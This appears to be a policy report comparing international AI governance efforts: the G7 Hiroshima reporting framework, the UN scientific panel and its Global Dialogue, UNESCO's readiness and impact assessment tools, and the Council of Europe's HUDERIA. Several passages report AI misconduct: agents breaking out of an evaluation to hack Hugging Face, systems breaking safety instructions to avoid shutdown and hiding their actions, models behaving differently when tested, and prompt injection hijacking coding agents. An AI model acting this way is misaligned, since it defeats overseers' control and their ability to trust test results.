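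Many large companies don't publicly acknowledge any AI risks, so even a vague report is an improvement. Saeri's team searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none, and the team estimates that the share is 62% among the largest 1,000.

Writing a report can also change a company internally. University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants. Many valued preparing the report as much as publishing it, because departments had to agree on terms and responsibilities, according to the OECD blog post *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. Salesforce, which has reported twice, presents transparency as a commercial advantage in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. That is plausible for a company that sells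 to other businesses, because those customers may well ask about risk before they sign.

The British companies, however, were legally required to report a quantity, so investors could see whether it rose or fell. Hiroshima reports are voluntary and mostly descriptive. The climate example is therefore a better argument for making AI reports compulsory and numerical, as the EU has begun to do with some duties on developers, than for expecting the current Hiroshima reports to change behaviour.

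Critics can also argue that unchecked reports reward good writing. A supplier that admits its system dangerously misranks one patient in 500 would look worse than a competitor with a worse system that writes only that it tests "rigorously". Bogen and colleagues found signs of this problem in the first round. Some companies under heavy public scrutiny gave less detail than they could have and pointed readers to documents of their own choosing, while some small firms mixed real information with promotion.

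Even an honest answer may reveal little about safety. Version 2.0 has a box for isolated and secure test environments. A company could truthfully tick it and still have a model break out of its test environment, as OpenAI's models did before they hacked Hugging Face. To judge the isolation, a reader would need to know how often it had failed and who had tested it.

When the Tokyo researchers presented a draft system for scoring the reports, several participants objected strongly. They feared that rankings would discourage companies from taking part and lead those that did to write for show. They were right about scoring unverified text, because the scores would mostly reflect how well the reports were written. But a careful company gains little from its extra work if nobody can tell it from a careless one. Independent checks would help more than scores. As a modest first step, Bogen and colleagues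 recommend that companies state which parts of a report an outsider has audited, who audited them and what they found.

Saeri and colleagues recommend changing the questions. Version 2.0 doesn't require a company to list the risks it faces or match each one with a safeguard, so companies can focus on subjects they find comfortable. In the documents Saeri's team read, 85% of general-purpose AI developers acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend). A standard list of risks would reveal such omissions with little extra effort.

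The 16 organisations that have reported twice offer the first chance to see whether disclosure changes what companies do. The OECD plans a new analysis of reports submitted by 15 January 2027, according to its *Inside AI risk management*. Comparing the two rounds will be difficult because the questions changed. A company that ticks a box in 2026 for a safeguard it didn't mention in 2025 may have adopted it since, or may have had it all along.

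## The United Nations advisory body and scientific panel

In the G7's reporting system, companies describe their own risks and nobody checks the answers. The United Nations General Assembly instead appointed 40 independent specialists in February 2026 to assess what research shows about AI, on condition that they don't prescribe what governments should do about it. They have since published a preliminary report and at least two shorter briefs, which contain plenty of evidence a regulator could use but no procedure for managing risk. Governments discussed the report in Geneva in July 2026 and didn't agree on a procedure either.

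### From the advisory body to the panel

The idea for the panel came from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which advised UN Secretary-General António Guterres in 2023 and 2024. According to Minkara (2026), the advisers spent nearly a year mapping the gaps in international discussions of AI and concluded that governments needed facts grounded in science. They recommended a scientific panel in their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*.

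The advisory body had also considered sorting AI models into four levels of risk, the idea the OECD commented on in 2024. Governments could have built a procedure on this classification by attaching a duty to each level. Instead, they started with evidence, committing in the September 2024 Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance.

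Governments then had to decide how much influence they should have over the panel. According to Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted a way to guide the panel's administration and a bigger role in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke saw the dispute from the developing countries' side, having represented a bloc of 134 of them in UN negotiations on AI. Both sides agreed more easily that the panel needed protection from large technology companies, because industry pays for so much AI research.

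### The panel's mandate

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which sets out the panel's mandate, without a vote on 26 August 2025. Members serve for three years. They elect up to three vice-chairs and two co-chairs, and the co-chairs must include one person from a developing country and one from a richer country. They may set up working groups and consult outside experts informally.

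Each year the panel's members must produce one summary report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and they can add thematic briefs when they see a need. They work by analysing existing research. The Assembly did not ask them to test AI systems, so they depend on what other researchers have chosen to study. According to UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*, the panel will not set rules or enforce standards.

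The panel and the dialogue cannot address military AI. In a UN General Assembly draft from June 2025, negotiators described only the Global Digital Compact as non-military. By the 17 July draft, they had applied the limit to everything the panel and the dialogue do, and they kept that wording. The panel interprets the limit as also excluding some chemical and biological risks, so it can assess whether a chatbot would help a terrorist make a pathogen, but not whether it would help an army.

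The panel may not last, because the UN General Assembly can reconsider its terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that begins in September 2027. By then the panel should have published one full annual report.

### The vote on the members

The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to Newsday (2026), and Guterres recommended 40. The members elected two co-chairs from among the 40: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

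The United States requested a recorded vote on the list. States approved it by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The other 72 member states did not vote.

The American delegation called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". It wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" new technology. As Newsday reported, the delegation also warned that authoritarian governments might influence international bodies on AI, and complained that the UN had not chosen the members transparently.

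The complaint about regulation doesn't fit the panel's mandate, which doesn't allow it to prescribe policy. The United States had also let the resolution pass without a vote six months earlier. The complaint about selection is stronger. UN offices screened the candidates and states voted on all 40 names together, so a government that objected to one member couldn't approve only the other 39. Ukraine, for example, supported the panel but abstained because of the Russian member, who it said had close links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

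Links to companies are also a concern. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. The British representative asked the members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion. The request was sensible because the Assembly had left the panel to write its own procedures.

### Staff and donors

The Assembly gave the panel no budget of its own. The panel's preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) lists four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder. Its secretariat acknowledges that the panel could not have done its work without them. The report doesn't include the amounts, although the Assembly had called for voluntary contributions to be made public.

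The report lists 21 people in the secretariat. Three of them, from the United Nations University, helped with editing and drafting, and nine were rapporteurs from other parts of the UN, such as UNESCO and the human rights office. The three drafters answer to the panel on content and to the university on administration, which gives panel members control over the text.

The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat. According to Oweke, governments had been unwilling to give it that job because UN bodies with overlapping roles in AI compete for mandates and donations. The governments had wanted the panel to draw on the whole UN system. The nine rapporteurs partly meet that aim, but the office still supplies most of the other staff.

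### How the members wrote the preliminary report

The members first met in March 2026 and released their report on 1 July. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Ressa told reporters at the launch that they had written the text in about a month and a half, according to the United Nations transcript.

The text has 386 references, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not explain how members searched for studies, which ones they rejected or how they weighed conflicting results. The text uses words such as "may" and "likely", but has no confidence scale to distinguish a finding based on one experiment from one based on fifty.

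The members handle disagreement just as loosely. In a disclaimer, they describe the report as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in every detail, but they don't identify the disputed details or record who disagreed. This is a real gap because, by the panel's own description of its mandate, the UN had asked them to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus.

They do better when studies conflict. On jobs, they cite both a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI and Danish data showing almost no effect. They also list seven subjects on which they can't yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on the labour market, how much AI would help non-state groups cause a pandemic, and whether existing governance instruments work.

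Ressa described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people from very different backgrounds had to agree on it. A regulator can therefore treat the findings as cautious. But without a record of the dissent, nobody outside the panel can tell how much more concern some members would have expressed, or whether others thought the report already expressed too much.

The document shows signs of haste. In the summary, the members compare the jobs of 2018 with those of 1945, but in the main text what is evidently the same comparison starts in 1940 and covers only the United States.

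### Findings on risk

The members divide their findings into seven domains, from the science of AI to child safety. The table gives some of the evidence on particular risks and what a regulator would still need to rate each one.

| Risk | Evidence the panel cites | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | One monitoring organisation assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 | How many more exist |
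| Chatbots used for mental health | Studies documented harmful responses in 9% of interactions | How often such a response leads to injury or death |
| Political and commercial persuasion | People found false claims from chatbots as persuasive as true ones | How many people meet such claims outside experiments |
| Hijacking of coding agents | Hidden instructions worked in up to 84% of attempts | How often attackers try this |
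| Medical mistranslation | In Tigrinya, "intravenous antibiotics" became "intravenous insecticides" | How many sentences a system gets wrong |
| Loss of control | In laboratories, AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid shutdown | How likely this is in ordinary use |

This evidence is most useful for identifying risks. To analyse a risk, a regulator needs to know both its likelihood and its consequences, but the studies often cover only one. The panel is hardly to blame for this gap, since it can only review existing research.

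The members pay particular attention to AI agents, which they call "a governance step change". One study they cite found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. The members found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and they found growing evidence that agents already break them in some cases. They warn that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but they don't estimate how likely that is.

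They also treat the concentration of computing power and model development as a risk. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. Most governments therefore rely on systems they cannot build or inspect.

### Safeguards and the evidence dilemma

Some developers now hold back models that exceed risk thresholds the developers set themselves. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found no standard evaluation or outside verification to support these thresholds. Companies also design most of the safety tests, and officials mainly see the results that companies choose to share.

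The tests are becoming less informative too. A model may have memorised the answers during training, and the best models now score almost perfectly on many older tests, so the results can't show which of them is more capable. Some models can also detect that they are being tested and may behave differently, so a good result may reveal little about how they will behave when customers use them.

The members counted over 40 types of governance instrument, including laws, technical standards and voluntary codes. They concluded that these rarely include any measurement of how well they work in practice. Human oversight has the same weakness, because nobody has turned it into a measurable requirement that makes clear when a person must step in.

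This leaves governments with what the members call an "evidence dilemma", in which they must either act now on weak evidence or wait for better evidence that may arrive too late to prevent the harm. The members do not recommend either course. Guterres, who is under no such restriction, told governments "Do not wait" when he introduced the report, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

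A risk threshold is one practical way out of this dilemma, because it lets a government decide in advance which test result will lead to which action, instead of starting the debate when the result arrives. The panel describes the thresholds companies have set but does not propose any for governments or explain how to write one.

### What a regulator can use

The report has several useful points for the safety officer at the hospital with the system for ranking emergency patients. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI considers task-specific AI easier to govern in high-stakes settings than general-purpose AI. It wants evaluators to examine the whole deployed system, including its users, not only the model. It also warns that adding a human reviewer doesn't automatically improve outcomes. The hospital plans to have nurses recheck low-ranked patients, so the warning is a good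 reason to measure how many errors the nurses catch.

She would even find triage results for an AI assistant in a national health app, which reached 93% diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product. This supports testing a system on local patients before buying it. But the panel doesn't report how many of the errors in the other 7% of cases were dangerous, so she couldn't tell whether the assistant would meet her limit of five dangerous errors a year.

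A health ministry could use the report to choose subjects for new rules or to argue for independent testing, but not to decide which risk to tackle first. The members did not explain how they selected "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, and they rated none of them for likelihood or severity. The report is an evidence assessment, as the Assembly requested.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

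Bengio and Ressa's panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Assembly had created the dialogue in the same resolution as the panel, for governments and others to discuss cooperation and share good practice. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants attended. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants.

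Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions, in which governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. The EU's representative stressed the need for a credible scientific baseline. The American speaker, a White House adviser, emphasised adoption and economic growth.

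The two ambassadors who chaired the dialogue, from El Salvador and Estonia, summarised it afterwards. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists their four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI holds promise for development if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks
- gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions need sustained investment
- human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout a system's life
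- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone

Any government could accept all four without changing a law. They don't include a common test, a threshold or a duty to report incidents. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups had asked for much firmer content, including impact assessments before deployment and outright bans on uses such as social scoring and mass biometric surveillance.

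Tanner and colleagues report that experts who met on 23 July to review the summer's summits had mixed views of the dialogue. Several thought the panel had helped the UN move beyond capacity-building into safety and security, and some saw the dialogue as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. They also noted that governments have so far agreed to hold only one more dialogue.

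The next dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a harder job than their predecessors because the Assembly told them to hold consultations between governments and seek "common understandings on priority areas". Those could include a shared way to assess risk, but the resolution doesn't require one.

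### The briefs since July

The panel's first thematic brief is about the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while under evaluation. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio names three conditions under which people could lose control of an AI system: its goal differs from what they intended, it can act on that goal, and its surroundings leave it free to do so. He says all three were present that summer in a real system rather than a laboratory. That partly fills a gap in the July report, where much of the evidence on loss of control came from laboratories.

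The members conclude from the incident that people neglected basic cybersecurity and, more seriously, that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The members do not predict a severe loss of control, but they don't find the uncertainty reassuring.

They also review incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. Qinghua Lu, a member from Australia, thinks these practices need adapting because they may not be enough for more capable agents. A regulator could use this as a list of things to look into, but it would still have to decide which incidents to report and to whom.

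The panel had published a second brief, on capacity-building, by 20 November. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises the panel's findings. Countries can benefit from AI without building the most advanced models, but systems that perform well in English may fail in other languages, and users can get around safety protections more easily in some of those languages. The panel suggests that countries develop evaluation sets (collections of test questions) with native speakers. A government ministry could act on this suggestion, which is closer to practical advice than most of the July report.

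### The climate comparison

The panel has less in common with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which governments commission assessments of climate science, than its supporters' frequent comparisons suggest. The table draws on Oweke's account of both panels.

| | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a full assessment | Six to seven years | One year, with briefs in between |
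| Who writes the working rules | All member governments | The panel itself |
| What governments do | Help set the questions, review drafts, approve the summary | Appoint members, receive updates, discuss the report |

Bengio defends the AI panel's model by arguing that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts. At the launch, he cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example and said that people who had seen it had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart. Ressa thinks a report without prescriptions can be used in Washington, Beijing and Manila. Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, also says the lack of recommendations protects the panel.

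Their best evidence is the panel's record so far. Members from the United States, China, Russia and Iran agreed on a text about AI risk within four months of their first meeting. In September the panel published a brief that bluntly criticized safety at a leading American company. If governments had had to approve the brief line by line, the American delegation could have tried to soften it.

But this independence makes the findings easier for governments to dismiss, because no government has approved them. The IPCC's procedure is slow, but a government that has approved a summary will find it awkward to dispute the science afterwards. The United States voted against appointing the AI panel's members, so it can ignore the report without contradicting itself.

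### The case against the model

Critics say that description alone doesn't lead governments to act. At the launch, an AFP reporter argued that the IPCC had spent years explaining the science without success, until many of its experts began telling governments what to do. Bengio replied that the dialogue exists to deal with policy. Ressa said the prescribing would happen in Geneva, but the governments there prescribed no action when they met a week later.

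In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide, then reversed the decision after 18 days. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that both steps rested on executive discretion rather than a procedure set out in law. When an Al Jazeera reporter asked the panel's co-chairs why they had not recommended an international body to examine models before release, Bengio answered that recommendations were not their role.

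The other main complaint is that the panel is too slow. The figures in the report run only to May, and Ressa admitted at the launch that this already felt like a while ago. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a faster design, in which working groups would publish reports twice a year and extra ones on urgent subjects. An advisory council would review the annual report to give it political legitimacy. The panel's briefs now do some of what the paper proposed, and the one on the Hugging Face incident appeared within months. According to Oweke, though, the briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

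Tucker and colleagues question the panel's independence, the quality its supporters value most. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel, so she is not hostile to the idea. They want the panel to publish its method, show where members disagree, rate its confidence in its findings and disclose each member's interests. They also want it to disclose how much each donor gave and on what conditions. These requests are fair, and most would be easy to meet. The European Medicines Agency, for example, already has a searchable database of its experts' interests.

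They also object that the panel warns against relying on developers' own evidence and then relies on it. The report does this in places. For example, the panel cites Anthropic's own announcement when describing what Anthropic's Mythos model can do. That may be unavoidable when only the developer and a few partners have access, but the panel could have marked such evidence as coming from the developer.

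Two of their criticisms go too far. They say the panel covers the everyday harms of existing systems much less thoroughly than catastrophic risk, but the panel devotes long passages to children, deepfakes and neglected languages. They also say it neglects rules already in operation, such as the EU's AI Act and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. The panel does mention the EU's requirement to report serious incidents, although it says little about how well such rules work.

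Members also come closer to giving advice than the co-chairs admit. They write in the report that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, and they call a UN platform for talks with developers a "promising option". If the mandate allows these statements, it probably also allows them to describe how a regulator could assess a risk step by step.

Bengio's distinction between facts and preferences is a good reason for the panel not to set risk limits, since how much risk to accept depends on what people value. The panel has less reason to avoid describing a procedure, because users could fill in their own limits, as they do under ISO 31000. In its planned brief on governance instruments and how to evaluate them, the panel could compare existing procedures and report which ones have reduced harm, without telling any government which to adopt.

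## UNESCO's expert group and its assessment tools

UNESCO has written two assessment tools for governments to use, whereas the UN's scientific panel is not allowed to prescribe policy. Both tools come from UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which 24 independent experts drafted and 193 governments adopted in 2021. The Readiness Assessment Methodology examines a country's laws, skills and infrastructure. The Ethical Impact Assessment examines a single AI system and is the only one that covers rating and treating a particular risk.

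### How experts and governments wrote the text

UNESCO's member states asked for a recommendation in November 2019. In March 2020, the director-general appointed 24 experts from all of UNESCO's regions. They worked online because of the pandemic, according to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They produced a first version in about six weeks, revised it after a worldwide consultation and sent it to governments that September.

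UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) records that 48 member states then sent comments on the draft, and that UNESCO's staff spent two months working them into the text. Member states nominated their own technical and legal experts to negotiate the revised version. About 300 people took part, representing 102 member states and 49 observers. They covered so little in their first session, five days in April 2021, that they added 12 days of informal talks. In those talks they went through more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs.

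Russia, the main critic of the two tools, wanted UNESCO to offer them only on request and argued that evaluation was not UNESCO's job. Many states disagreed, and the chair refused to consider new amendments so late in the negotiations. But negotiators had already added the words "interested Member States" to the paragraph on the tools, so no government has to use the tools. Russia also persuaded the others to add that states apply the whole text "on a voluntary basis", but Russia and Iran failed to delete a reference to the precedence of human rights.

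The final text still has the experts' structure and the 11 policy areas from the draft that governments received. The rapporteur's record shows what each government asked for, and outsiders cannot learn this much about most of the BRICS texts.

### What governments committed to

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) places no legal duty on the governments that adopted it, and mostly describes what they "should" do. They should set out a procedure for assessing the impact of AI systems, particularly for public authorities, and make sure that humans always take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment. They should also help develop international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", but the text doesn't specify those levels or set a deadline.

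Under the five-kind test, the Recommendation is a statement of principles with a long list of tasks for governments. It has still led to more practical work than the BRICS leaders' 2025 statement, probably because governments assigned the two tools to an organisation with permanent staff.

### Assessing a country

UNESCO's staff drafted the readiness method with advice from a second group of more than 20 experts, who also served in a personal capacity. UNESCO launched the method in Prague in December 2022. It has five dimensions. The table gives shortened sample questions from UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023).

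| Dimension | Sample questions |
|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | Is there a data protection law? Do public bodies need special approval before they buy AI? |
| Social and cultural | How far do women lag behind men in internet use? Is there data to train AI in indigenous languages? |
| Scientific and educational | How many publications on AI ethics are there per person? |
| Economic | What share of job vacancies requires AI skills? |
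| Technological and infrastructural | What share of people has electricity? How far away is the nearest data centre? |

An independent consultant or research organisation carries out most of the assessment, supported by a national team that ideally includes members from several ministries, universities, civil society, business and UNESCO. After a launch event and training, the team collects answers, holds a workshop halfway through to deal with missing data, and presents a draft report at a second workshop. The final report includes a roadmap that UNESCO designs in consultation with the government. Countries can ask for a new assessment later to track their progress.

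UNESCO sets no fixed duration for its assessments. Chile's took about a year, and India's involved eighteen months of work, according to UNESCO (2026). India's assessors consulted more than 600 people, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026).

The method is closest to a classification because it gives a ministry categories for describing its country, although the final report also includes recommendations. None of its indicators counts AI incidents or the people they harmed. A government could use the method to find out that it has no rules for buying AI, but not to decide whether a hospital should buy a particular system.

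### How many countries have finished

The method is usually said to have reached nearly 60 countries, a figure that ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) attributes to UNESCO's social sciences directorate. This is the number of countries UNESCO has "worked with", not the number that have finished the assessment.

At least five countries have finished reports: Chile, India, Bangladesh, Cambodia and El Salvador. The real total is probably a good deal higher. Bangladesh's report is on the UNDP website as *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025), and Cambodia's is the *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026). Some countries are only beginning. AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026) reported a launch as late as May 2026.

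### Chile's report and what followed

UNESCO worked on Chile's assessment with the government and the firm Foresight Consultancy. They wanted to recommend updates to Chile's National AI Policy and ways to develop institutions to govern AI.

The assessors found a generally optimistic view of AI in Chile, according to Indice Latam. They recommended that the country prioritise laws on data protection and cybersecurity, write AI strategies for municipalities, study AI's effects on culture and the environment, attract investment in infrastructure and retrain workers. They also proposed a specialised body to oversee AI policy and suggest improvements to regulation.

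Chile has since done several of these things. It enacted a cybersecurity law and a data protection law in 2024, and in May of that year the government updated its AI policy and sent Congress a bill to regulate AI. The report probably had little influence on the two laws, because both bills were already in Congress when UNESCO launched its method. It is more likely to have influenced the policy update, since the assessors wrote their recommendations with that update in mind. But the government had already planned the update, so the report may have changed its content or only confirmed what officials already wanted.

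### Assessing one AI system

UNESCO's second tool, the *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), is much closer to a risk framework. It is mainly for officials who buy AI systems for public bodies, though companies can use it too. A public hospital that wants an AI system to rank emergency patients would start the assessment before choosing a supplier, then return to it during the purchase and at regular intervals afterwards.

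The first part, on scoping, has four stages.

1. Describe the system. The hospital records its purpose, users and setting, partly with categories from the OECD's classification.
2. Check whether AI is justified. The hospital explains why it prefers AI to a method without algorithms, such as a better paper checklist for nurses. It also has to consider whether anyone could use the system for social scoring or mass surveillance, which the Recommendation rules out, and whether its effects could be irreversible or involve life and death. Ranking emergency patients clearly could, so a person must make the final decision.
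3. Assign responsibility. The hospital names whoever has the last word on the project and considers which perspectives its team lacks.
4. Plan consultation. It identifies the people the system will affect, including those with the least power over it, and decides how to involve them.

The second part covers seven subjects: safety and security, fairness, sustainability, privacy, human oversight, transparency and accountability, and public awareness. For each, officials answer questions about safeguards and then list possible benefits and harms. Under fairness, for example, the hospital must describe any difference in accuracy between groups, which should show whether the system misranks elderly patients more often than young ones.

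Officials rate each harm on the same four factors as the OECD's due diligence guidance, but choose from fixed options for most of them. The table applies the factors to a seriously ill patient who dies after the system ranks her too low.

| Factor | Options | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Moderate or minor, serious, critical, catastrophic | Catastrophic, because she loses her life |
| Scope | Who is affected, directly or indirectly, and for how long | The patient directly, her family indirectly, permanently |
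| Remediability | Very low, low, medium, high | Very low |
| Likelihood | Low, medium, high, very high | Unclear |

UNESCO's likelihood ratings are unclear because the levels are defined only in words, from "low" (the harm is improbable) to "very high" (it is highly probable). At the hospital's expected error rate, a dangerous misranking is improbable for any one patient but almost certain to happen to someone within a year, so two careful officials could choose opposite ends of the scale from the same test results. UNESCO could easily fix this by stating whether the rating is per patient or per year.

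After rating a harm, officials note how far the existing safeguards reduce it and what other safeguards they need. They also describe the extreme cases that would justify stopping the system immediately and the cases that call for an investigation. Here the hospital could enter its limit of five dangerous errors a year.

### Does it lead to a decision?

Before officials continue past the scoping part, UNESCO expects them to establish that the Recommendation doesn't prohibit the system and that using AI is proportionate. A city that wanted to score its citizens' behaviour could not proceed past this stage.

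After that, the result serves mostly as a record. UNESCO's guidance on the ratings has no formula for combining them and no score at which a hospital should refuse to buy. A hospital could rate a harm as catastrophic and very likely, describe its safeguards, and still sign the contract while following the instructions. UNESCO says one aim of the tool is to give buyers "space" to reflect, and it lets them judge how extensive any safeguards should be.

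The tool still counts as a procedure, the fourth of the five kinds, because it has a named user, ordered stages, criteria for rating harm and a place for the user's own stopping rule. It is weaker than ISO 31000 because UNESCO asks for the stopping rule only after officials have rated the harm, when they may already be keen to finish the purchase. A hospital could avoid this problem by writing down its limit before it rates the harm.

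The focus on buyers is a strength. UNESCO suggests sending parts of the form to bidders and using their answers to help choose a supplier. A company that ignores a hospital's questions may lose the sale, whereas it can ignore the G7's questionnaire without penalty. The approach works less well for a small clinic buying a standard product from a large foreign firm, which may decide that one contract isn't worth the paperwork.

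### Donors, consultants and the American withdrawal

UNESCO has depended on outside money from the beginning. The Netherlands and Kuwait supported the first negotiating session in 2021, a Saudi foundation supported its Arabic interpretation, and Japan supported the second session. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, has since supported India's readiness assessment and is UNESCO's partner in work on Chile, Brazil, Senegal and Morocco.

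UNESCO relies heavily on consultants to carry out its assessments. A law firm, Ikigai Law, was the implementing partner in India. The consulting firm PMCG, which produced *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine*, started work there with UNESCO at a public event in Kyiv. UNESCO adapts each assessment to the available budget, and one consultant may cover several countries, so the quality of the reports is likely to vary with local funding and the firm hired.

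The United States was not a UNESCO member in 2021, so it only observed the negotiations. It rejoined in 2023, then announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of December 2026. UNESCO said at the time that the United States provided about 8% of its budget. Donors pay for part of the assessments, which could therefore continue after the withdrawal. The bigger threat is to the permanent staff, who train the national teams and would have to revise both tools as AI changes.

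The UN Development Programme (UNDP) also carries out national AI assessments. *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 that UNDP completed between 2024 and 2026, and ten more are under way. In a small ministry, a second long questionnaire may take up the time of the few officials who could be acting on the first.

### Policies on paper

The most serious objection to the readiness method is that it rewards governments for having documents. For example, it records whether a data protection law includes enforcement and compensation, but not how many violations the authority has punished or how many inspectors it employs. A country whose regulator has no staff could therefore give the same answer as one with an active regulator.

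Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*, which covers the country's report, credits El Salvador with "strong legal structures", including data protection and cybersecurity laws, and describes it as a regional leader on readiness indicators. The laws may well be good, but their existence doesn't show whether anybody enforces them.

UNESCO anticipated the objection. It explains in its guidance that the detailed questions are meant to test whether laws are effective as well as whether they exist, and it encourages teams to add evidence that the form doesn't require. For most laws and policies, UNESCO also asks whether anyone has assessed their "efficacy". This only partly answers the objection, because the team reports whether an evaluation exists but doesn't have to carry one out, and countries with few researchers will often have none to report. A long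 series of "no" answers would at least show a government where it lacks evidence on whether its laws and policies work.

The Recommendation also includes plans for a separate UNESCO method to evaluate AI ethics policies against defined objectives, before and after adoption. This would address the objection more directly than adding questions to a readiness form, but it would be harder to negotiate with a government that, like Russia in 2021, doesn't consider evaluation part of UNESCO's role.

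The objection is weaker against the Ethical Impact Assessment, because several of its questions require results. Officials must report how they tested the system's robustness, what they found, and whether its accuracy differed between groups. A supplier with a well-written policy but no tests would have nothing to enter. But UNESCO encourages public bodies to publish their completed assessments and does not require it, so patients may be unable to see the answers, and outsiders cannot count how many hospitals or ministries have completed one.

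## The Council of Europe's committee and its impact assessment method

Like UNESCO, the Council of Europe has written an impact assessment for AI systems, but its governments also negotiated a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The treaty would oblige states to manage the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it was still not in force in late 2026. Organisations can use the voluntary assessment method, HUDERIA (human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment), to get from a first description of an AI system to a plan for dealing with the harm it could do.

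### Three committees in seven years

The work has passed through three committees. The Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which worked from 2019 to 2021, recommended what a treaty should contain. The Committee on Artificial Intelligence then negotiated the treaty and adopted HUDERIA. In January 2026 a committee with a wider remit, the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies, took over the work on both.

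The committee's members are the governments of the Council of Europe's 46 member states. Each state has one vote, and the organisation pays the travel costs of one delegate per state, according to the *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025). The full committee meets twice a year for three days.

Outside organisations can attend as observers but cannot vote. In April 2026 the committee admitted 34 of them, including ISO, the International Chamber of Commerce and the European Trade Union Confederation. Governments still control admission. Türkiye objected to the International Network Against Cyber Hate, and the committee postponed its decision on that group, as the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) records.

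The treaty negotiations were open to states outside Europe. The United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico and the Holy See took part, as did the EU and six other non-members, including Australia and Argentina. Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI* reports that 68 representatives of civil society, universities, industry and other international organisations were closely involved.

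### Who drafted the method

A working group of the first committee asked the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to design an impact assessment. The institute submitted its proposal, *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework*, in September 2021. This first draft of HUDERIA combined context-based risk analysis, consultation, impact assessment and mitigation, which are still the main parts of the method.

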